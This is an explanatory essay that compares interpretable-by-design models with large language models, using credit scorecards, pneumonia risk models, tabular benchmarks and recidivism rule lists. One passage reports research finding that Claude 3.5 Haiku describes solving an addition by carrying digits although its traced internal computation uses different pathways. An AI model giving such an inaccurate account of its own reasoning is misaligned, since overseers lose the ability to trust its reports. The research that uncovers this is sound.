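# The gap between interpretable-by-design models and large general-purpose AI systems

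## What it means for a model to be interpretable by design

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by fitting the formula to examples. Some formulas are short or orderly enough for a person to follow from input to output. Others have billions of numbers, and not even the people who built them can follow them in full. Interpretability researchers offer two responses. One is to constrain the formula in advance so that people can read it, as builders of medical risk scores and loan scores have often done. The other is to train whatever performs best and explain it afterwards, which is the approach almost all makers of today's chatbots have taken.

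A credit score shows how simple the first route can be. According to Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_nx_n$$

Here *p* is the probability that the applicant repays, each *x* is a fact about the applicant, and each *b* is a weight learned from past loans. If every *x* is a yes-or-no entry, each weight amounts to a number of points. Suppose a lender starts everyone at 500, adds 60 for accounts that average more than eight years old, adds 45 for a record without late payments, and subtracts 35 for a debt ratio above 40 per cent. An applicant who meets all three conditions scores 570. If the cut-off is 600, she can work out by hand that the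 deduction for her debt ratio put her below it, since she would otherwise have scored 605.

Nobody can do the same for a sentence from a chatbot. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes research on the company's Claude models, says that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do." A model carries out the strategies it learned in training through billions of computations for every word it writes. More than a year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

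The scorecard performs a narrow task, with a fixed kind of input and one fixed thing to predict. The chatbot is a general-purpose system, a model that handles many kinds of task that nobody fixed in advance. Such a system is usually a large language model, which learns by predicting text. A lender knows before training which quantities should appear in the scorecard's formula, but drawing up such a list is much harder for a system that has to both debug code and summarise a contract.

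### Built-in structure, later explanation, and faithfulness

A model is interpretable by design if its own structure, fixed before or during training, lets a person read a specified part of how it reaches an output. Rudin (2018) describes such models as "constrained in model form" in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, probably the best-known argument for them. For example, the designer might require the model to be a sum of terms, use only a few inputs, or raise its output whenever a certain input rises. Rudin doesn't think one definition of interpretability can serve every domain.

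For language models, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, propose a sharper test: the readable parts must lie on the path of the computation, so that changing one of them changes the output. The scorecard passes easily. Cut the 60 points to 50 and the score drops by 10. The category has a soft edge, though, because Gao and colleagues also admit hybrids in which some information flows around the readable parts. (The developers of Steerling-8B, a language model with built-in concepts, have proposed formal conditions.)

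A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output, made afterwards by a separate method. It might be a heat map over the words of the input, a written justification, or a simpler second model that imitates the first. Lipton points out that this approach sacrifices no predictive performance, because the original model is unchanged. However, the explanation is not guaranteed to match the original computation. Rudin argues that an imitation that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary, while one that agrees 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent. An imitation can also agree closely with the original while using different information. If a lender's model uses income, for example, an imitation that uses postcode might reproduce most of its decisions because income and postcode are correlated.

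Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Researchers test it by making a change and checking whether it has the predicted effect. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it, even in simple addition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When asked how, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the activity inside the network and found two parallel pathways. One estimated the total at about 92. The other worked out only the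 last digit, using what amounts to a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these yield 95, and neither pathway carries a 1. The researchers suggest that the model learned to write explanations by imitating human ones and learned to add by a different process.

The trace is itself a post-hoc explanation, made through a simplified stand-in for the model. There is more reason to believe it than the carrying story because researchers tested it with an intervention, and the carrying story has no comparable support. The same "6 plus 9" component was also active when the model predicted the year of a journal citation. When the researchers replaced it with a "9 plus 9" component, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which is the change in the last digit that the trace implies.

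Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge by inspection whether an explanation is faithful to a model's reasoning, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would not reflect the model's reasoning. A better test is erasure, which involves deleting the words the explanation ranks highest to see whether the decision changes, then deleting the lowest-ranked words to see whether it stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation of a complex model to pass every such test, so they want faithfulness measured by degree.

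They also hold built-in explanations to the same standard. A claim that a model is interpretable by design has to be checked. Some researchers, for example, had treated attention, a mechanism that weights the words of a text, as inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on whether the weights reflect how the model decides.

### Readable by whom, and for what question

Lipton divides transparency into three properties that people often conflate. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step makes sense on its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether anyone can prove that it converges to a single solution. A linear model with ten thousand inputs may be decomposable but is too large for a person to simulate, and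 a compact neural network could be easier to simulate.

Reading a weight correctly also does not necessarily teach the reader something true about the world. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity, yet the calculation is equally visible in both cases. A readable structure helps little when individual inputs have no meaning. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) observe in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a single pixel gives no clue to why a classifier labelled a picture as it did.

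Interpretable designs differ in which parts a person can inspect. In a scorecard, a person can read the weights on the inputs. Other models derive named concepts from an image, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and base the verdict on them. A person can inspect those concepts but not how the model derived them from the pixels. In a short list of if-then rules, a person can follow the whole computation. Which of these is enough depends on who is asking. A refused applicant who wants to know which entry to change can find out from the scorecard's points. An auditor who wants to rule out any use of race has to see every input to the formula, including those that could stand in for race. Lipton asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to first say in which sense.

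### How a transformer produces a word

Most large language models use an architecture called the transformer, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. The model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It processes these lists using weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one text to the next. The numbers it computes for a particular text are called activations.

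The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feedforward block, which processes each position separately. The feedforward block contains neurons, each of which compares the incoming list with a pattern stored in its weights and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. Each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, a table of weights converts that total into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, from which the system draws the next token.

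Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually come next in a large body of text as probable as possible. The training loss measures how poorly the model predicts those tokens, so lower is better. It is the average of −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 25 per cent would have a loss of 1.39.

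Leaving aside some rescaling, the logits for the next token are

$$\Big(x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(\mathrm{Attn}^l + \mathrm{FFN}^l\big)\Big)\,W_U$$

where $x_0$ is the list for the latest token, the sum runs over the attention and feedforward outputs of all *L* layers, and $W_U$ is the final table. Oddly enough, this looks like the scorecard: a total made of separate contributions. The trouble is in the terms. Each entry on the scorecard depends on one fact about the applicant. Each term here depends on the layers below it and, through attention, on the earlier text as well, and the numbers come without names.

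### Why single neurons are hard to read

If every neuron stood for one thing, an engineer could at least label them one by one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that a person could understand. Under this hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction, or particular mixture of neurons, and the directions are almost perpendicular.

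Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to observe when it represents more features than it has dimensions. It had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

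Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours and at about −0.81 on the two features further round. The network's non-linear function sets negative values to zero, which removes the −0.81 but leaves the 0.31 as interference. If features are rarely present, they rarely occur together, and the network gains more from the extra features than it loses to interference. Larger networks can represent many more features this way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

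As a result, one neuron's activity blends several features, and no single name fits it. However, Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over from their toy networks to real ones, and Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's hypotheses. The overlap may also be useful. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), strong superposition gave lower losses, which fell roughly in inverse proportion to the model's width. The paper suggests that large language models may not fit the weak-superposition assumption of earlier theories. If that is right, a design that forbids overlap gives up part of what makes bigger models better. The alternative is to separate the features after training with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite a model's activity as entries from a large dictionary.

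### The claimed trade-off, and seven cases to test it

The concern that forbidding overlap may reduce accuracy is one version of a much older claim that the more readable a model is, the less accurate it will be. Mumuni and Mumuni describe a general trend in which rule sets and linear models are more readable and deep neural networks are more accurate, though they add that simple models are competitive on simpler problems. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, especially when the data have meaningful columns. She criticises a chart of the trade-off from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which has no units on its axes and no data behind it. In her own work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data, and correcting those errors brought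 significant improvements. This is one project described by a committed advocate, but it is believable that readable models help people find and correct such errors.

Broader comparisons have produced mixed results. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks in which opaque combinations of models beat readable ones by a limited margin, and another study, on public-policy problems, that found no direct trade-off. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen methods on 216 tables of real-world data and found that methods that search explicitly for sparse structures take significantly longer to train. All sixteen methods are interpretable, so the results are more useful for choosing among readable models than for measuring the disadvantages of readability itself.

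Nearly all of this evidence comes from narrow tasks. Gao and colleagues say that readable models have historically lacked the expressive power that language tasks require. They think newer designs can stay competitive, but researchers have mostly tested those designs at small or moderate scale. The trade-off could easily be negligible for loan decisions and severe for chatbots. It could also involve something other than accuracy, such as longer training, the labour of labelling concepts, or lost profits for a company that sells a secret formula.

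Seven cases test the claim, ordered from narrow tasks to general-purpose systems. The first three, on deaths from pneumonia, reoffending, and credit, use tables of data in which every column already has a name. The fourth uses images, where the inputs are pixels, so the designers must supply the named concepts. The last three are about language models: transformers that Anthropic and OpenAI redesigned to be easier to interpret, Steerling-8B, and the leading commercial models, which their developers train first and explain afterwards. The commercial models have no interpretability built in, but they are included because the other designs would have to replace this practice.

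## Predicting pneumonia deaths with an additive model

Hospitals have to decide whether to admit a patient with pneumonia or prescribe antibiotics and send them home. In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could help by predicting each patient's probability of death. The plan was to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) explains why the project's most accurate models, which were neural networks, were never used on patients.

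On one of the project's datasets, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5. The margin was wide, but the researchers still chose logistic regression.

The researchers became wary of the network because of a rule learned by another of the project's methods, a less accurate one that derived if-then rules from the same kind of records. The rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the data because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to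 admit would send asthmatics home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

The researchers assumed that the network had also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. They could have fixed that, for example by removing the asthma column and retraining, but they couldn't find out what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive care and so looked safe. Logistic regression had made the same mistake about asthma, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it.

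An engineer could find the asthma problem without a readable model by switching the asthma entry in a patient's record from no to yes and watching the network's prediction fall, but only if somebody already suspected asthma. In a network, the effect of asthma can also depend on every other input, so checking one patient reveals little about the next. In a slide talk, Caruana (2017) imagines a model trained on a million patients that scores 0.95 on held-out data, and insists that it is still unsafe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it. The asthma story is good evidence that high test accuracy isn't enough, but weaker evidence that reading a model will uncover every problem of this kind.

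### How the model works

Two decades after the original project, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of its datasets with a different kind of model. The data cover 14,199 adults with pneumonia, of whom 1,542 (10.86 per cent) died, and record 46 facts about each patient, such as age, temperature, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The model is a generalised additive model with some two-input terms:

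$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here *p* is the probability of death and $\beta_0$ is a baseline. Each $f_j$ is a curve that converts one fact about the patient into an amount of risk. Logistic regression is the special case with only straight lines and no pair terms. An additive model can represent risk that stays flat until age 50 and then climbs, which a single weight on age cannot do.

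Each $f_{jk}$ is a two-dimensional map for a pair of inputs whose effects depend on each other. For example, risk rose with age in patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it was highest in the youngest. Separate curves for age and cancer could not represent this difference.

The usual modern version of this model is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. Boosting means building a prediction out of many small corrections. The computer starts by giving every patient the average risk, about 11 per cent, and records the error for each one: +0.89 for a patient who died, −0.11 for a survivor. It then fits a shallow decision tree to those errors using only age. The tree might show that the predictions are too low for patients over 80 and too high for those under 50. The computer adds a small fraction of that correction to the age curve, recalculates the errors, and does the same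 with the next input. After the last input, it returns to age and repeats the cycle many times. The corrections have to be small because the first inputs would otherwise absorb effects that belong to later ones. All the trees fitted to age depend only on age, so they add up to one curve.

Caruana and colleagues then added the pair terms, ranking the 1,035 possible pairs of the 46 inputs by how much of the remaining error each could explain. They kept ten based on cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of the fitting, so the model had 56 terms in total. The researchers also repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples of the patients, and the spread among the results gives each curve a rough error bar.

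Finally, the method shifts each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. A point above zero therefore means more risk than average, and an editor can delete a whole curve without biasing the overall level of the predictions.

The age curve sits at about −0.27 until age 50, crosses zero at around 70, and reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. It has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. They are less sure about the jump at 86, where the error bars are wider. Doctors may treat the very old differently, or the jump may be an artefact.

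The strange shape of the heart-rate curve led the researchers to a quirk in the records. Heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91 per cent of patients, and nobody had a value between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the data had apparently entered all normal heart rates as 0.

The asthma term was negative again. An editor can remove it or redraw it by hand so that asthma raises the score. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains these associations too. Researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed either one. I think this is stronger evidence for readable models than the asthma finding, which those researchers already knew about.

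### One patient's score

The numbers in this example are invented, though the arithmetic is the model's own. The patient is 82, has asthma, and is breathing fast.

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 |
| Age 82 | +0.20 |
| Respiration rate 36 | +0.35 |
| Blood urea nitrogen 60 | +0.40 |
| Temperature 38.2°C | −0.05 |
| Asthma | −0.30 |
| Age and respiration rate together | +0.05 |
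| All other terms | −0.15 |
| Total | −1.70 |

The total is in log-odds, and the conversion to a probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.70}} \approx 0.154$$

so the model puts her risk of death at 15.4 per cent. Suppose the hospital admits everyone above 18 per cent. She goes home. If a doctor deletes the asthma term, the total rises to −1.40 and the risk to 19.8 per cent, and she gets a bed. If the doctor redraws the term as +0.30, the risk is 25 per cent.

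We can't tell from the data which of those two edits is better. Asthmatics in the records usually received intensive care, so there is little evidence of how they would have fared without it, and the doctor has to supply that knowledge. Asthmatics in the test set had the same good care and outcomes, so either edit would probably also lower the model's AUC on the test patients, and a hospital that chose its model by test score alone would pick the unedited one.

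### Accuracy in the original study

Caruana and colleagues also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. It had 195,901 patients for training and 3,956 inputs. These are the AUCs for both tasks:

| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
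| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Random forests and boosted trees combine so many decision trees that nobody can read the whole model. The additive model with pairs beat both on pneumonia and nearly tied with boosted trees on readmission. All the pneumonia scores are within 0.015 of each other, and very different models often score this closely on tabular data.

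Two details weaken the pneumonia result. Logistic regression used age bands and similar categories drawn up by medical experts, and when the additive model had to use the same categories, it lost about 0.01, most of its lead. The table also omits the neural network. Elsewhere in the paper, Caruana and colleagues put the network's advantage over logistic regression on this dataset at about 0.02. If that carries over to the newer comparison, the network would score around 0.863, slightly ahead of the additive model. This estimate is too rough to rank the two, but it means the paper shows a readable model matching tree ensembles without clearly showing that it matches the neural network the 1990s project rejected.

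### What remains hard to read

The readmission model has 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to study the graph of each one. Caruana and colleagues instead sort the terms by how much each adds to a particular patient's risk, and find that fewer than 100 usually matter for any one patient.

Even the short list has to be read carefully when inputs overlap. One patient had a predicted readmission risk of 93 per cent, and the top four terms were the number of hospital stays ever, in the past twelve months, in the past six months and in the past three. Each of those periods contains the next, so a new admission raises all four counts. The model split the effect of frequent illness among four curves, and might have split it differently if trained on slightly different data. For another patient, the top six terms were all drugs, mostly cancer treatments and drugs given alongside them. Together they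 multiplied the odds of readmission by more than four. A doctor can reasonably give some weight to that combined effect, but little to the share assigned to any one drug.

Overlap between features also makes the model harder to repair. If an engineer deletes the asthma column from the pneumonia data and retrains, the curves for wheezing and chronic lung disease may take over part of the misleading effect. Editing the asthma curve after training avoids this, but it doesn't correct any part of the effect that the other curves had already absorbed.

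Pair terms also make the model harder to read, because a reader has to combine the age curve with every map that involves age to see how age affects a patient's score. This is manageable with ten pairs, but 3,956 inputs allow about 7.8 million. The model leaves out any effect that needs three inputs at once, so some of its readability comes from ignoring patterns that a network could use.

Patients whose blood urea nitrogen wasn't measured had a lower risk of death, probably because doctors didn't order the test for people who seemed well. Skipping the test would not lower a patient's risk. Like the vaccination weight in Lipton's example, the curve shows an association rather than a cause, as Caruana and colleagues state explicitly.

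### Newer benchmarks

Supporters of EBMs still describe them as competitive. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), for example, says they compete with random forests and XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, on several widely used datasets. *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark that its maintainers keep updating, is a harder test. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reproduce its October 2026 rankings, which cover 99 entries on 51 datasets. They built one of the ranked models but have no obvious stake in the EBM's rank.

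TabArena uses Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and sets an untuned random forest at 1,000. For methods that benefit from tuning, the table below shows the version that combines several tuned models.

| Method | All 51 datasets | 38 classification | 13 regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 1,845 | 2,144 |
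| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 1,185 | 1,183 |
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

By the standard Elo formula, LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 71 per cent of all datasets and 66 per cent of the classification datasets, which most resemble the pneumonia problem. Elo counts wins but ignores their size, and the two models are closer than their ratings suggest. On TabArena's measure of the average gap to the best method on each dataset, the EBM trails by 20.6 per cent and LightGBM by 17.1 per cent. The EBM seems to do worse on regression, where the target is a quantity, although 13 datasets leave a lot of uncertainty. A single tuned EBM, which someone who wants one set of curves would use, has an overall Elo rating of 1,220.

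On tabular data, then, interpretable models are less accurate on average than well-tuned boosted trees, though the gap is usually small for classification. Rudin's claim that interpretability need not reduce accuracy still holds for particular problems, perhaps including pneumonia, but not as an average over many datasets.

### Tabular foundation models

A newer kind of system, the tabular foundation model, ranks at the top of that table. It trains once on a huge number of tables, often entirely synthetic ones. To use it on a new problem, an analyst supplies rows with known answers alongside the rows to predict, and the model fills in the missing answers without further training. It is general-purpose for tabular data, but it is not readable, since even TabAbax, a small example, has about 29 million parameters.

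These models have improved quickly. When TabArena launched in June 2025, version 2 of TabPFN rated below LightGBM, though it came first on 11 datasets. By October 2026, foundation models held the top ten places. Their accuracy gains are smaller than the ratings suggest. *TabTune* (2025) reports typical gains of 2 to 4 percentage points over boosted trees, and adds that trees may still be preferable for large, well-labelled problems in a single domain. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 classification datasets and XGBoost averaged 0.828.

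The lead also looks smaller under conditions closer to a hospital's. Cheng and colleagues report results on BeyondArena, a set of 142 datasets that includes tests on later time periods and unseen groups. The best foundation model leads LightGBM there by about 280 Elo points, compared with about 550 on TabArena. This comparison is only rough because the two benchmarks rank different sets of methods. BeyondArena also doesn't include the EBM.

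A foundation model would almost certainly have made the same asthma mistake if its examples came from the same hospital records. Asthmatics in those records tended to survive, so the model would predict that the next one will too. There would be no asthma curve to redraw, so an engineer would have to alter the example rows and hope that the predictions changed in the right way. Cheng and colleagues summarise the mechanistic study as finding that these models rely on simple similarity to the labelled rows. That might one day support explanations such as "these past patients resemble this one", but it would not give a doctor a complete list of effects to check.

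Foundation models therefore threaten to replace additive models wherever people choose a model for its accuracy, although boosted trees had already replaced them in many of those uses. The threat is smaller where someone has to inspect and correct the model before use. Still, a hospital that insists on readable curves now gives up more accuracy than it did in 2015, and it should measure the loss on its own data.

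### Use in hospitals and insurance

There is little documented use of these models in hospitals. The 1990s project chose logistic regression for its next stage, and Caruana and colleagues tested their additive models on past records. They describe what doctors would see "in the actual deployment", but report no deployment and no trial in which the model changed a patient's care.

Insurers have used additive models for longer, mostly the simplest kinds. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, call the generalised linear model the most popular statistical model for insurance claims. It is additive and fits a straight line for each numerical input unless the actuary specifies otherwise. Actuaries have been slow to adopt neural networks as their main pricing method, partly because they see these models as black boxes. A premium affects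 customers, regulators, shareholders and reinsurers, who may all want to know how it was calculated.

Laub and colleagues list what a pricing model needs beyond accuracy. It should show the exact effect of each input and each pair of inputs, rank the inputs by importance, and leave out those that hardly matter. Its curves should be smooth, and some should only rise or only fall, since a worse claims history should generally not lower a premium. The jumps at ages 67 and 86 that interested Caruana and colleagues would be a problem in pricing, because an insurer would have to justify to customers why their premiums changed sharply at those birthdays.

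Their own model uses a small neural network for each input or pair of inputs and adds up the outputs. For inputs whose effect must run in one direction, it uses a grid of values that cannot break that rule. They tested it on simulated claims, 50,000 at a time, with ten inputs, two of which were pure noise. The model discarded both and found the three true pairs. It also predicted average claims with a lower root-mean-square error than linear models, an EBM, boosted trees and an ordinary neural network.

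This was a favourable test, because the simulated claims came from a formula with only one-input and two-input terms. Laub and colleagues acknowledge that this probably helped the EBM and the older additive model, and it must have helped theirs too. They report that their model also did better than the alternatives in most comparisons once real insurance data are included. These tests on datasets are not evidence that an insurer has replaced its linear model with a neural one.

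## Predicting reoffending: a short rule list against a secret score

American judges and parole boards often consult a score that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. One of the best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), sold by Northpointe, now Equivant. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), COMPAS had assessed over a million offenders since 1998. The software uses answers to 137 questions to give each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for general reoffending and another for violent reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

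Nobody outside the company can check the calculation. Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated to understand from models that a company keeps secret, and puts COMPAS in the second group. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation describes a weighted sum much like the scorecard for loans. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the outline for violent reoffending, which amounts to

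$$-w_1(\text{age}) - w_2(\text{age at first arrest}) + w_3(\text{violence}) + w_4(\text{education and work}) + w_5(\text{non-compliance})$$

The last three terms are subscales that combine answers to several questions. The company has published the names of the terms, but not the weights or how it calculates each subscale from the answers.

### A public alternative

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether a readable model could match COMPAS. Their program, CORELS, searches for short lists of if-then rules. From records in Broward County, Florida, it produced this list for predicting whether someone will face a new charge within two years:

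1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

The first rule that applies determines the prediction. The list predicts that a 22-year-old with two prior offences will reoffend, and that a 30-year-old with the same record will not.

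Angelino and colleagues tested the method on 6,907 records by cross-validation, holding out a different tenth each time. The ten resulting lists differed slightly from the one above, mainly in their age bands, and were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0 per cent of the time on the same people, if a medium or high score counts as a prediction of reoffending. Half a percentage point is three or four people in a test group of about 690, so the two are effectively tied. The researchers also tried random forests and seven other methods, and found no statistically significant differences.

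### How the search works

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

$$R = \text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda K$$

where *K* is the number of rules before the final "otherwise" and λ is a penalty for each one. The Florida lists used λ = 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct at least half a per cent of the training cases, or about 31 people, to be worth including.

CORELS had about 122 conditions to choose from, such as "18 to 20 and male". These can form about 5 × 10²⁰ different lists of up to ten rules, and checking them all would take a laptop 21 million years. CORELS found the best list and proved it was the best in about 36 seconds, after examining 28 million partial lists.

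It can skip so many because once a rule has decided someone's case, no later rule can change the decision. The share of people misclassified so far, plus the penalty for the rules so far, is therefore a lower bound on *R* for every list that starts with the same rules. Suppose the best list found so far has three rules and misclassifies 33.5 per cent of people, so its *R* is 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 34.5 per cent, its *R* must be at least 0.345 + 0.010 = 0.355, so the program discards every list that starts with those two rules.

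Other bounds remove more candidates. A rule that decides fewer than half a per cent of cases can't reduce errors enough to offset its penalty, even if it gets all of those cases right. When two beginnings contain the same rules in a different order, the program only has to continue the better one. It also finds people with identical recorded facts but different outcomes. Any list must give them all the same prediction, so it will be wrong about at least as many people as the smaller group contains, and the program can count those errors in advance. This last bound mattered most on the Florida data. Without it, the search ran for over two hours and hit its memory limit before finishing.

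The proof of optimality shows only that no list built from those conditions has a lower *R* on the training data. It doesn't guarantee accuracy on new people or rule out a better model of another kind. The evidence on those points comes from the test against COMPAS and the other methods.

### How much the tie in accuracy shows

In the Florida data, 46 per cent of people faced a new charge, so predicting "no" for everyone would be right 54 per cent of the time. COMPAS and the rule lists improve on that by only about 12 percentage points. This low limit on accuracy makes it easier for the rule lists to match COMPAS.

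In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a linear formula with two inputs, age and number of prior convictions, nearly matched COMPAS. CORELS had already achieved a similar result with rules that used only age and prior offences. The usual comparison of two inputs with COMPAS's 137 exaggerates the contrast. According to Rudin and colleagues' breakdown of the documentation, the general score uses 26 questionnaire items and two ages. The other questions serve different purposes, including the violence score.

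Dressel and Farid also reported that people recruited online, with little or no expertise in criminal justice, predicted about as well as COMPAS. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, object that the experiment made the task unusually easy. Participants saw only a few relevant facts, learned after each answer whether they were right, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. A judge must sort through far more material and rarely finds out what happened afterwards.

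Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested these objections in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. Under conditions close to the original study's, they got nearly the same result, with accuracies of 64 per cent for people, 65 per cent for COMPAS and 68 per cent for their own logistic regression. But people did worse than the algorithms on three other datasets, especially when they received no feedback.

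Their study also shows why accuracy can be a poor measure. In one dataset, only 11 per cent of people were rearrested for a violent crime, and COMPAS was 89 per cent accurate, about the same as predicting that nobody would be rearrested. In two datasets built around another risk tool, the LSI-R, the researchers added ten facts on subjects such as employment and substance use. This barely changed their regression's accuracy, but it made the regression better at ranking people by risk. In the dataset with the lowest reoffending rate, the half it ranked as riskiest contained 80 per cent of those who reoffended, compared with 74 per cent for the LSI-R and 58 per cent for human participants.

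So two inputs may be enough for a yes-or-no prediction and still leave out information that a court could use. Equal yes-or-no accuracy also doesn't show that the CORELS list ranks people as well as COMPAS does. However, a logistic regression, which is readable, made the best use of the extra facts. These results are a reason to collect more information about defendants, but they don't justify a secret formula.

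Readable models can produce graded risks too. Rudin gives an example from RiskSLIM, a program that builds small points systems. This one has five yes-or-no items about age and past arrests, four worth one point and one worth minus one. A total of −1 means an 11.9 per cent risk of arrest within three years, 1 means 50 per cent, and 4 means 95.3 per cent.

### The dispute over race

The news organisation ProPublica, which accused COMPAS of racial bias in 2016, made the Florida records public. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled higher-risk, and that white defendants who did reoffend were almost twice as likely as black ones to be labelled low-risk. ProPublica also fitted a regression to the scores and concluded that being black raised a person's score even after allowing for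 criminal history and sex.

Rudin and colleagues reject that last conclusion because the regression assumed that the effect of age is linear. To estimate the effect, they plotted people's raw scores against their ages. Someone with no criminal history before the current arrest should have close to the lowest score possible at their age, so the bottom edge of the plot should show the effect of age alone. Along that edge, the general score falls more slowly as people get older, by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50, and 0.021 a year after that. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, so a regression that models age incorrectly can attribute part of age's effect to race.

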